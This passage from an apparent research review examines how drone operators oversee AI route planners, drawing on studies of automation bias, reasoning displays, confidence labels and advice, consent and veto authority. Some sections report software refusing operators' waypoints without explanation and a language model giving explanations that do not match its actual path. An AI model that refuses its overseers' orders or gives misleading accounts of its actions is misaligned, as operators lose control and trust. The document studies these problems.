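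The paper's finding about gamers fits the first half of that account, because people who often played video games were more likely to trust the planner too much. But the 10% difference in performance is between two groups of gamers who had read material priming them in opposite directions, so it doesn't show how much either group differed from gamers who had read nothing. The paper suggests priming operators during training and regularly throughout missions. That could backfire if it made every operator equally suspicious, regardless of the planner's record.

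The largest experiment on the question found that knowledge of AI also affects how people treat its advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. In some trials they got no advice. In the others, they then received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their answer. The adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing.

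Participants with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Confidence also mattered. People who had identified no aircraft correctly in five practice rounds later changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

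These figures measure how often people changed their minds, whether or not they were right to. The advice was correct in about half of the trials, and changing a wrong answer to a right one counts as a switch. The task was also very hard for most people. The average practice score was 2.65 out of five, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by listening to an adviser.

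The percentages therefore don't apply to routing. A route has many alternatives instead of one, operators usually get longer than ten seconds, and a planner that was wrong half the time would be withdrawn. The participants also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an operator usually sees the planner's route first, so the experiment may understate how strongly a suggestion influences people. The more useful finding is that operators' knowledge of AI and confidence in their own skill affect how they use the same advice, so two people at identical control stations may need different training.

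### Future officers and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets' results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analyzed the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

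Across all these trials, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as sex, age and practice scores. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the civilians switched about as often with either description.

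Cadets were recorded as rejecting correct advice in 44.4% of trials, and civilians in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that reducing automation bias does not by itself reduce aversion to correct advice, but these figures probably overstate that aversion by a wide margin. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, almost exactly the number expected if it included every easier trial with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 44% = 519). If so, a cadet who had the right answer, received advice that matched it and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice. This would also explain the high rate, because otherwise, if half of the advice was correct, cadets would have rejected nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations.

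The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is more credible, but its cause is uncertain. The cadets had military training, knew more about AI, and were much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The statistical adjustment may not remove all the effects of that difference. The civilians had also taken part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were students answering a twelve-minute survey for a small course bonus, so the result is encouraging about future officers but doesn't show how working drone crews behave.

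### Trust over repeated flights

A survey covers a single moment, but an operator may work with the same planner for years. In *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 200 hours of tests that the Canadian company Ribbit carried out between 2021 and 2023. Ribbit's software handled the taxiing, take-off, flight and landing of a two-seat aeroplane while a pilot supervised from on board or from the ground. Two test pilots and three engineers later watched recordings of the flights and rated their trust at each point on a scale from 0 to 1.

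They also rated how much trust they needed before they would let the software continue. In this model, a person intervenes when the required trust exceeds the actual trust, so a pilot can take over without trusting the software any less. For example, a pilot whose trust stays at 0.7 will leave the software in control during level flight if they require 0.4, but will take over near the ground if they require 0.8 there.

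The need for trust in the software was low during taxiing, rose during take-off and was highest during landing. On take-off, the test pilot kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the software. Trust grew slowly during long stretches of steady flight, when the software held its course more precisely than the pilot did and gave a smoother ride.

Some interventions had little to do with safety. Pilots sometimes taxied by hand because the software accelerated and braked too gently for their taste. In other tests, which deliberately rocked the aircraft to measure its response, pilots accepted larger and faster movements when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew the software could control the movements more finely. A drone operator might likewise redraw a good route because a human pilot would have flown a different one.

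The ratings are weak evidence that low trust causes intervention. The five raters had all taken part in the original tests, and they judged their past trust partly by when the pilot had switched the software off. The ratings were therefore bound to match the interventions to some extent. Wang and colleagues link some of the distrust to physical sensations, such as a sudden drop of the nose just after take-off. An operator who supervises several drones from a distant control station does not feel these sensations, and so may feel no extra alarm when a drone turns towards a radar.

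## Does showing the planner's reasoning help operators catch its errors?

A drone operator can't feel the aircraft turn towards a radar, so they depend on the display to notice that something is wrong. Designers have therefore tried to make planners more transparent by displaying their goals, reasoning and expected results as well as their recommendations. In most experiments with unmanned vehicles, people use advice more accurately when they can see the reasoning behind it, mainly because they accept more of the good advice. The evidence is mixed on whether they also reject more of the bad advice, as oversight requires.

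### Three levels of transparency

Much of this research uses a model from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, began with Endsley's three levels of situation awareness and worked out what a machine would have to show to support each one. Suppose a planner recommends sending drone 2 to the bridge by an eastern route. At each level, the display would add something like this:

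| Level | What the display adds | A mistake it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Goal and proposed action | Drone 2 will film vehicles on the north bridge. The map shows the eastern route and the drone's fuel. | The commander asked about the south bridge. |
| 2. Reasoning | The planner avoided the western route because of a radar reported at 21:00. It chose drone 2 over a closer drone because drone 2 has a night camera. | The operator knows that the radar has since moved east. |
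| 3. Projected outcome | The drone should arrive between 01:30 and 01:50 and can stay for 35 minutes. Fog may make vehicles hard to identify. | The convoy will cross at 01:15. |

An operator can use the display to catch each of these mistakes only if they have other information to compare it with. Someone who doesn't know when the convoy is due will see nothing wrong with arriving at 01:30. Facts missing from the planner's data are even harder to notice. If the planner has no record of a missile battery east of the river, its reasons for the eastern route will look complete, and the operator has to notice that the battery is missing.

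An operator doesn't always need all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an emergency, the proposed action and its likely outcome may be enough. They also don't expect transparency to increase trust in every case. If a display shows that a planner is unreliable, the operator ought to trust it less.

The third level is hard to display well because people misread probabilities. Raising the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks like a small change, but it cuts failures from five routes in 100 to one. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over single numbers, such as a band around the projected path that widens as the planner becomes less certain. More detail doesn't always help. In one air traffic experiment they review, colours and symbols that showed uncertainty helped people judge an automated system, but adding projected paths did not significantly improve people's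 accuracy.

### RoboLeader's reasons

The best evidence that reasons can help people catch errors comes from *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017). In this simulation, 60 students and local residents, average age 21, supervised a convoy of a crewed vehicle, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle as it travelled through a town. Over three half-hour missions, a program called RoboLeader suggested 18 route changes, of which 12 were right and six were wrong. Participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commander.

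All participants had the information they needed to judge each recommendation. Icons on the map marked possible hazards on the planned route, and the commander sent messages reporting whether a hazard was real or had cleared. The three groups of 20 differed only in what RoboLeader displayed. One group saw just the recommendation. Another also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw the recommendation, the reason, and how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information.

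| RoboLeader's message | Wrong changes accepted, out of 6 | Correct rejection rate | Good changes rejected, out of 12 | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 46% | 0.85 | 93% |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 81% | 1.10 | 91% |
| Recommendation, reason and age of the information | 2.65 | 56% | 0.75 | 94% |

Participants correctly rejected bad suggestions much more often when they saw a few words of explanation, and the number of good suggestions they turned down did not change significantly. The explanation probably helped by telling them what to check. Someone who read that RoboLeader's suggestion was meant to avoid a bomb could look for the commander's latest message about that bomb. Without an explanation, participants had to work out which of several icons and messages had prompted the suggestion.

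Adding the age of the information removed most of the gain. Wright and colleagues think it made the message ambiguous, because participants learned that a report was four hours old but not whether that made it unreliable, and many dealt with the uncertainty by accepting RoboLeader's suggestions. It didn't confuse everyone, though, since six of the twelve participants who judged all 18 suggestions correctly were shown the age.

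A planner could interpret the age of a report for the operator instead of just stating it. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which colours showed how reliable each piece of information behind a recommendation was, taking its age into account. When the task became demanding, performance dropped less among participants who saw the colours than among those who did not. That experiment used a different task, so it can't show whether colours would have made RoboLeader's third message helpful, but the idea would be easy to test.

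In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also showed participants the hazards on the alternative route. Giving reasons then had little effect on how often participants accepted wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. People who can compare two routes for themselves may need an explanation less. A reconnaissance planner that draws the known threats along both routes might therefore give operators some of the benefit of a written reason.

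The first experiment also shows why trust ratings are a poor test of a display. Participants who saw only the recommendation and reason caught the most errors but gave RoboLeader the lowest average trust score of the three groups. The group that also saw the age of the information gave it a significantly higher score, though they caught far fewer errors.

RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so participants were often reminded to be careful, whereas a drone operator may go weeks without seeing a bad route. The simulation also paused while participants decided, although they took only about eight seconds on average. Real drones keep flying while the operator reads the planner's reasoning.

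### Two hundred missions with an imperfect adviser

A larger experiment from the University of Western Australia produced almost the opposite pattern. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 short missions each. In each one, they chose between two unmanned vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The importance of each factor changed between missions, and conditions such as rain could alter the figures. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had up to 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle.

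For 100 missions, the display showed little more than the weight the adviser gave each factor. For the other 100, it also showed the adviser's calculations as bar graphs, with a symbol for each condition included. If the adviser had left out the rain, for example, the graph had no rain symbol, and if it had miscalculated the rain's effect, the graph showed the wrong number. A careful reader could find every mistake by comparing the graph with the map.

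With the fuller display, students accepted more good recommendations, made correct decisions faster, and reported lower workload and more trust. The share of bad recommendations they rejected did not change.

Accuracy can improve without better error detection. Suppose the adviser is right in 75 of 100 missions. A student who accepts 80% of the good advice and rejects 60% of the bad makes 60 + 15 = 75 correct decisions. If a better display raises the share of good advice accepted to 88%, the student makes 66 + 15 = 81 correct decisions but still accepts 10 of the 25 bad recommendations.

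The fuller display may have persuaded students as well as informed them. It labelled one vehicle "better" and the other "poorer" on each factor and put a green border around the bar of the vehicle the adviser preferred. When the adviser was wrong, these labels could be wrong too. A student in a hurry could count the green borders, see that they matched the recommendation and press "accept" without comparing anything with the map. Students who found a mistake still had to work out whether it mattered, because one in ten of the good recommendations also contained a mistake too small to change the answer.

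Earlier experiments described by Tatasciore and colleagues mostly fit this pattern. Mercado and colleagues in 2016 and Stowers and colleagues in 2020 asked people to choose between two plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. In both experiments, participants chose more accurately when they could see more of the software's reasoning, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. Some participants also saw warnings about the limits of the software's information, for example that nobody knew how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. These warnings could also improve results, such as by raising hit rates.

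Two previous experiments by the Australian group, one of which put participants under time pressure, measured how often people accepted good advice (the hit rate) separately from how often they rejected bad advice. Transparency again helped mainly by raising the hit rate, and it made people more inclined to agree with the adviser. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, however, participants who saw more of the reasoning rejected less of the bad advice and became worse at telling it from the good.

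Another experiment by the group suggests that people make better use of the reasoning when they expect the adviser to be unreliable. In 2023, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions how reliable the adviser would be. When participants expected an unreliable adviser, greater transparency helped them reject more bad advice and made them less likely to turn down good advice. When they expected a reliable one, greater transparency did not make them less likely to accept its mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that participants did not read the explanations closely enough when they expected the advice to be right. If so, showing the reasoning will help operators least in catching the errors of highly reliable planners, which are the kind armed forces want to buy.

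### Confidence labels

A planner could also mark which of its recommendations are less certain. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this by showing about half of their students a confidence label with each recommendation. The students learned in training that "highly confident" meant the adviser was 90% sure and "somewhat confident" meant it was 60% sure.

Students who saw the confidence labels did no better overall than those who did not. They clearly paid attention to the labels, because when the adviser was only somewhat confident they rejected more of its bad advice, took longer and reported a higher workload. But they also rejected more of its good advice. The label made them more suspicious without making them significantly better at telling good advice from bad. The fuller display of reasoning didn't help them do so either, even though a low-confidence label would seem to be a good cue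 to read it.

Suspicion alone brought little improvement, partly because the adviser was highly confident in about half of the 200 missions and somewhat confident in the rest.

| Strategy | Correct when highly confident | Correct when somewhat confident | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 150 |
| Reject everything marked "somewhat confident" | 90 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 130 |

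Rejecting doubtful advice without checking it makes the results worse, because even the doubtful advice is right more often than not. An earlier experiment, by McGuirl and Sarter in 2006, had a more encouraging result. Pilots used an aid for handling in-flight icing, and those who could see how confident it was in each case were less likely to follow it when it was wrong. But when the aid reported low confidence, it was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting its advice was usually correct. Some pilots reported rejecting all of its low-confidence advice.

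A routing planner good enough to buy would probably be more like the Australian adviser, with even its less certain routes usually right. A low-confidence label on such a planner's route is a useful prompt to check it only if the operator has some way of doing so. The label helps least when the planner's confidence rating doesn't account for missing information. A planner with no information about fog in the valley could mark a useless route "highly confident", and students in the experiment were less likely to reject bad advice when it carried that label.

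### Army pilots and an extra panel

A study of experienced pilots produced a much stronger warning against transparency. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 24 Army aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, at the U.S. Army's aeromedical laboratory. In each of four ten-minute sessions, the pilots had to watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and balance fuel tanks, all at once. When a computer model estimated that a pilot was overloaded, software could take over one of these tasks. It did each task about as well as a beginner, or slightly better.

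In two sessions, an extra panel showed the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act. In the other two, the pilot saw only a row of switches. Vogl and colleagues call these displays transparent and opaque. They also varied how jobs passed between the pilot and the software. In voluntary handoffs, the software suggested a change and the pilot decided. In forced handoffs, it took or returned jobs without asking.

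Vogl and colleagues conclude that the transparent display increased workload, while the opaque one gave pilots a better understanding of the situation and of what would happen next. Their published averages support only part of this conclusion. They recommend opaque displays by default in demanding operations, and transparent ones for training or on request.

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
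|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload, out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

Comprehension was better with the opaque display, mainly when the software forced the handoffs, but self-rated workload was nearly the same in all four conditions. The finding that transparency increased workload comes from a statistical combination of ten measures. Only two of them, multitasking and the monitoring of warning lights, differed significantly between the displays. The researchers reversed the signs of both scores so that a higher number would mean more workload. The table above uses the original signs, and it shows that pilots did better on both measures with the transparent display. They were also much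 better at projection, which means predicting what would happen next. Unless the published table contains an error, the study is weak evidence that transparency increases workload.

The results on handoffs are more consistent. Pilots understood the situation better when they had approved the handoff, whichever display they used, and they also handled radio calls better. Part of the reason is that one of the comprehension questions was about which jobs the software had recently taken over, which is easier to remember after approving the handoff. But this is also a practical advantage of asking for consent, since an operator who has approved a drone's new route at least knows that the route has changed.

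When handoffs were voluntary, pilots also spent less time looking at the fuel task while the software was running it. With the transparent display, the task's share of their viewing time fell from 33% to 14%. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust, although the pilots' own trust ratings did not differ significantly. The drop could also mean that pilots were checking the software less, even though it ran the task imperfectly. Viewing time would also fall if a supervisor approved a drone's route and then stopped watching the drone.

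The study did not measure how well people catch wrong advice. The researchers did not plant bad recommendations for pilots to reject, and the extra panel showed the pilot's workload and the software's thresholds rather than the reasons for a route. The study is more useful as a test of whether a busy pilot benefits from another panel.

### Why the results differ

The pilots' results came from a different kind of task, but the RoboLeader and Australian experiments are similar enough to compare. Both used young participants with little relevant experience, and in both the software was wrong between a quarter and a third of the time. Lack of time is also unlikely to explain the difference in their results, since RoboLeader's users decided in about eight seconds, even with the simulation paused, and the Australian students had up to 25 seconds.

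The number of decisions may matter more. RoboLeader's users judged 18 suggestions in an hour and a half, while the students judged 200 in about two hours, including training. People making that many similar decisions have good reason to look for a shortcut, such as relying on a row of green borders.

The most important difference is probably how much work it took to check the advice. RoboLeader's reason was a single claim that participants could compare with one message from their commander. To check the bar graphs, students had to compare several numbers and symbols with the map, recalculate the scores and apply the right weights. As the earlier calculation showed, a check is worth making only if its chance of exposing an error justifies the time it takes. The bar graphs may have done more to make the recommendation look well founded than to help students check it.

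Expertise could change these results, but the evidence doesn't show in which direction. Tatasciore and colleagues note that studies of experts in fields such as ship navigation and nuclear plant control have generally found better performance with more transparent automation. Those experts often supervised a system continuously and stepped in when necessary, so the studies are weak evidence of how many bad recommendations a drone operator would reject.

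The Australian display also showed the adviser's actual mistakes, an advantage that newer planners may lack. A language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match the flight path. This could easily have happened in the prototype described earlier, in which a model rescaled the coordinates.

Transparency doesn't reliably raise the correct rejection rate, so an armed force can't assume that showing the planner's reasoning will help operators catch more bad routes. Transparency raised the rate in RoboLeader's first experiment and when Gegoff's participants expected an unreliable adviser. It made no difference among the 131 students, and it lowered the rate in Bhaskara's experiment.

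A transparent display can still be worth having if it stops operators from rejecting good routes. The operator in the break-even example rejected so many good routes that they made a 95% reliable planner's results worse by 65 routes in 1,000. If a better display raised that operator's hit rate from 90% to 98%, they would reject only 19 good routes instead of 95, and their review would improve the results by 11 routes, although 20 bad routes would still go ahead, as before.

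To find out whether a display also reduces that number, a buyer would have to plant wrong routes in training missions and compare how many of them operators reject with and without the explanation. Some of those routes should be wrong because the planner's data lacks a relevant fact, since an explanation is least likely to reveal that kind of error.

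## How much authority should the planner have?

Operators will miss some bad routes however good the display is, and at busy moments they won't look at a proposal at all. Whether the planner works by advice, consent or veto determines what the drone does in those cases.

| Situation | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator is slow | The drone keeps to its old route until the operator enters a new one | The drone keeps to its old route until the operator approves the new one | The drone turns when the countdown ends, even if the operator is halfway through a check |
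| The operator is absent | No route changes | No route changes | Every proposed change goes ahead |
| The operator misses a bad route | The operator enters it, with some chance of noticing the error while doing so | One click sends it | It goes ahead without a click |
| The operator rejects a good route | The drone flies the old route or one the operator draws | The same | The same, if the objection comes in time |

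Suppose three drones propose new routes at the same moment, and the operator needs 20 seconds to check each one. Under veto with a 30-second countdown, the operator finishes only one check before all three drones turn. Under consent, the operator checks all three, but the last drone stays on its old route for a minute, flying three kilometres at 50 metres per second.

Which is better depends on what the change is for. Let R be the chance that the new route is the right choice, S the loss from staying on the old route when the new one was right, and N the loss from flying the new route when it was wrong. If nobody answers, veto does better than consent when:

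R × S > (1 − R) × N

With a planner that is right 90% of the time, the two arrangements compare as follows for two kinds of proposal.

| Proposal | Loss from staying wrongly (S) | Loss from changing wrongly (N) | Expected loss under consent | Expected loss under veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn away from a newly detected missile battery | 20 | 5 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 |
| Save three minutes by flying close to a border | 1 | 20 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |

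A single planner could reasonably be allowed to avoid threats unless the operator objects, but be required to wait for approval before taking a shortcut. Deciding when it can act without approval requires knowing how reliable it is on proposals that go unanswered. That reliability may be lower than its average, because operators are busiest when the situation has just changed, which is also when the planner's data are most likely to be out of date.

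### The case for consent

In 2022, Rebensky and colleagues compared manual control, advice, consent and veto in a simulated reconnaissance mission. These levels applied to labelling targets rather than choosing routes, and the drones flew themselves in every condition. The 41 participants were 24 years old on average, and more than half had no experience with drones. Each watched four drones search several roads for soldiers, then chose a road without enemies for a supply convoy.

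Under manual control, the drones photographed possible targets and the participant labelled each one as friendly, enemy or neutral. Under advice, a drone suggested a label, but the participant still had to select it. Under consent, the label was already selected and the participant confirmed or changed it. Under veto, the drone filed its label as final and the participant could go back and correct it. This "veto" had no countdown, so it matches level 7 of the ten-level scale (act, then inform), not level 6.

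Each participant completed a five-minute mission under each condition. In each mission, the drones missed two of the 26 targets and, except under manual control, mislabelled two others.

| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
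| Rated effectiveness, out of 5 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Participants who chose a wrong road | 4 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 1 of 41 | 2 of 41 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than manual control and advice for identification, workload and distress, but did not differ significantly from each other. Advice brought almost no relief because participants still had to label every target themselves. They also rated it significantly less effective than manual control or consent.

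The argument for consent over veto rests on how well people caught the drones' mistakes. Under veto, participants left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest targets the drones had missed. That is what one would expect if people stop checking work already marked as finished. But there were only two errors of each kind per mission, and Rebensky and colleagues report no significance test for these results. The differences in wrong roads are also small enough to be due to chance.

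Participants did not improve much on the drones' identifications under either arrangement. If the identification score covers all 26 targets, someone who did nothing under veto would have scored 22 out of 26, or 85%. Participants averaged about 23 under both consent and veto, so they corrected roughly one of the drones' four errors.

Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but the researchers had removed six people whose trust ratings or number of manually taken pictures were far from average. This makes the experiment a poor test of extreme trust or distrust. Ratings of coordination with the drones also barely changed, from 3.2 to 3.4 out of 4, and between 10% and 20% of the answers to that question were missing. Participants may not have thought of the drones as teammates.

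Some participants said consent was more accurate than advice, although the drones were equally reliable in both. The wording may be one reason. Under advice, participants read that a drone "thinks" a target is friendly, while under consent they read that the drone had "marked" the target. A planner's route may likewise seem more certain when it is already loaded and needs only a click.

In 2002, Heath Ruff and colleagues tested people supervising up to four simulated drones. They too found that performance was better when the software asked for consent than under manual control or veto. Rebensky and colleagues suggest that manual control did not reduce operators' workload, while veto left them too far removed from the decisions.

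Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that a follow-up to Ruff's experiment found no difference between the levels of automation. They also point out that both experiments applied a single level to flying, navigation and mission management together, so it is unclear which of these tasks consent had helped with.

Their own 2006 experiment shows how a badly designed recommendation can outweigh the benefits of automation. Twelve people, most of them students or military personnel, each supervised four drones on a simulated strike mission. One version of the software predicted when the operator would be overloaded and recommended changing a drone's arrival time. When many plans had to change, people using this version performed worst, below even those who had only a text table.

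The predictions drew participants' attention away from current problems and toward future ones. Participants kept requesting later arrival times, which added to their work, and treated a possible overload 15 minutes away as seriously as one due in five minutes. Cummings and Mitchell compare this version to consent, but it only made recommendations, so it was closer to advice. Three people used each version, so the experiment is better evidence of how such a tool can fail than of which level of authority is best.

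In the veto version, the software armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within a time limit of up to 30 seconds. Operators with this version attacked more cancelled targets than those with two of the other three versions, although the differences were not statistically significant. Cummings and Mitchell think a veto may be unsuitable for weapons but more acceptable for reconnaissance, where mistakes usually do less harm. That argument is fair for small detours but weaker for a route that crosses a border or leaves a commander with footage of an empty bridge.

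### When to use a veto

A veto also requires the operator to decide when a problem is serious enough to step in. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this difficulty in 1999 with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. The group worked through incidents in a proposed system where aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only the exceptions.

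In one incident, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude just after beginning a climb, as rush-hour traffic approached. One controller wanted to control all the incoming aircraft, but others said this would overwhelm them. Controlling only the nearest aircraft would leave the rest free to make conflicting turns. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would produce too many messages. A general warning would be of little use because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The controllers did not agree on any of these options, and one suggested that the pilots had a better view of the problem.

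Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Early intervention may have to involve many aircraft, and it is hard to justify while the problem is still unclear. Later, the controller knows more but has less time to act. An operator could face the same problem when a drone turns unexpectedly towards a river. Stopping the turn at once may send the drone back towards a radar, but an operator who waits to find out why it turned may discover the mistake only after the drone has crossed the border.

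Experience may not teach the operator when to intervene. If the operator vetoes a route, the drone never flies it, so the operator doesn't find out whether the veto was necessary. A close call after a late intervention may also make the operator intervene too early for a while.

An alarm at a fixed threshold doesn't solve the dilemma either, because it tends to come too early to be useful or too late for the operator to have a choice. Dekker and Woods recommend that software show when it is having more difficulty. For example, a planner could show that the number of safe routes to the bridge has fallen from twelve to two, before none are left. The study explains the dilemma well, but it can't show how often operators would face it, because the participants discussed the incidents over static displays with no time limit.

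### When software can refuse the operator

Software can also have the authority to decide whether to carry out a person's order. In the 2024 simulator study by Agbeyibor and colleagues, described in the first section, the 27 participants used each of four versions of an AI pilot twice, once with 10 slow ships to investigate and once with 20 faster ones. In the simulation, the operator was on board the aircraft, so flying within range of enemy weapons would have endangered both.

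Participants were most frustrated with the "collaborative" version, which could refuse a requested waypoint and continue its own search. In interviews afterwards, they said this was mainly because it didn't explain its decisions. The experiment did not include a version that refused and gave a reason, so it is unclear how much of the frustration an explanation would have prevented. Participants also rated their own performance highest with this version, so frustration is a poor measure of whether the software was helping.

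If the planner refuses an order without explaining why, the operator may respond in the wrong way. For example, an operator who sends a drone to a bridge and sees it continue north can't tell whether it is short of fuel, avoiding a threat or malfunctioning. The operator may keep repeating the order when the sensible response would be to send another drone.

With 20 ships, participants had the best situation awareness when they could review the software's suggested search patterns. Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that involving people in decisions becomes more important as the pace increases. The benefit did not appear with 10 ships, and participants answered only one awareness question after each scenario, so the evidence for consent is modest.

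### A safety filter that overrules everyone

The collision-avoidance version of the AI pilot used a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that keeps an aircraft out of specified areas. The rule filters each command before it reaches the aircraft, leaving safe commands unchanged and replacing unsafe ones with the closest command that keeps the aircraft outside every known threat radius.

For one threat, the filter calculates a safety margin:

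h = d² − D²

Here d is the distance from the aircraft to the threat and D is the range of the threat's weapons. The margin is positive outside that range, zero at its edge and negative inside it. The filter then solves this problem again and again during the flight:

minimise ‖u − û‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The planner or operator gives the command û, and the aircraft follows the command u. The first part keeps u as close to û as possible, and the second limits how quickly the margin h can shrink. The designer chooses the function α, which must equal zero when h is zero so that the margin can't shrink any further. If there are several threats, u must satisfy a separate condition for each.

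Suppose a missile battery has a range of 6 kilometres, the designer sets α(h) to 0.5 × h per minute, and the drone can instantly change its speed in any direction. If the battery stays still, the margin h shrinks at 2 × d × c, where c is the drone's approach speed, so the highest approach speed the filter allows is h ÷ (4 × d). The planner orders the drone to approach at 2 kilometres per minute while moving sideways at 1 kilometre per minute.

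| Distance from the battery | Safety margin (h) | Highest approach speed allowed | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 km | 108 | 2.25 km per minute | Leaves the command alone |
| 10 km | 64 | 1.6 km per minute | Cuts the approach speed from 2 to 1.6 |
| 8 km | 28 | 0.875 km per minute | Cuts it to 0.875 |
| 6 km | 0 | 0 | Allows no further approach |

The sideways speed stays at 1 kilometre per minute, so the drone slides around the battery. If the planner had ordered it to fly straight at the battery, this simplified drone would nearly stop outside the edge. A real fixed-wing drone can't slow down that much and has to turn. The simulator therefore used a model of an aircraft that turns and a separate program that finds a path around the threats.

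The filter restricts the operator's overrides just as it restricts the planner's routes. If the bridge is 4 kilometres from the battery, an operator who clicks on it can't get the drone there, because the filter corrects that command too. This restriction is easy to defend for an aircraft with people on board, but a commander may be willing to lose a drone to find out what is crossing the bridge. Someone then needs the authority to reduce the protected radius or switch the filter off, and the display has to show clearly when they have done so.

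The filter also depends on accurate threat locations. Suppose the map puts the battery 10 kilometres north of the drone, but the battery has since moved 5 kilometres south. The filter calculates a comfortable margin of 100 − 36 = 64, but the true margin is 25 − 36 = −11, so the drone is already within range. The mathematical guarantee covers only the threats in the software's model, so the filter won't steer the drone away from a battery that is missing from it.

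Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues compare the filtered and basic versions in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, using what appear to be the same sessions. The filter greatly reduced damage in the 20-ship scenario, but missions took longer. It also made results more consistent, as the middle half of participants' combined scores for damage and time spanned 0.057 with the filter and 0.163 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

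But the filter sometimes failed in that scenario because no command could satisfy all its conditions at once. This can happen when threat areas overlap or when moving ships close in from several directions. The software gave no warning and kept flying the aircraft into weapon range, where it took damage unless the participant rerouted it by hand. At least five sessions ended with unusually high damage for this reason. A warning like the one Dekker and Woods recommend might have helped, since software can measure the shrinking set of safe commands.

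Agbeyibor and colleagues also report that, with 20 ships, the share of participants who passed the awareness question fell from 70.3% in the basic version to 44.4% with the filter. They suggest that participants relied on the filter too much or had too little capacity left to monitor it. However, their examples suggest that the question differed between versions. In the basic version, participants had to say how many red targets had appeared, while with the filter they had to name the emptiest quarter of the search area. The second question may have been harder. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the control station as much with the filter as without it.

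The damage after the failures is better evidence of overreliance than the awareness scores, because it shows that some people did not step in when they needed to. Even so, the filter made the missions safer overall. An armed force could keep that benefit and reduce the danger by having the software announce when it can't find a safe command and then switch to a preplanned manoeuvre.

### Does choosing a route make people better at monitoring it?

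One argument for keeping people involved in planning is that they understand a route better if they choose it themselves. A thesis from Dalhousie University in Canada, *The Impact of Automated Planning Aids on Situational Awareness*, tested this with simulated uncrewed vehicles. At the lowest level of automation, participants created the route. At the middle level, the software created several routes and participants ranked them. At the highest level, the software created and chose the route. Participants then watched the vehicles and intervened if one approached an unsafe area.

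The level of automation had no effect on situation awareness, visual attention, workload or performance. This result challenges a common reason for making operators plan by hand. Planning by hand may still help, since the experiment could have missed a small effect. The map may also have shown participants all they needed to monitor the vehicles, regardless of how the route was chosen.

The result is compatible with the experiment by Layton and colleagues, in which pilots who drew their own routes paid closer attention to a nearby storm. Layton's pilots were choosing a route, while the Dalhousie participants were watching for danger after the route was chosen. Drawing a route may help an operator notice that it passes too close to a radar without helping them notice any sooner when the drone later drifts off course.

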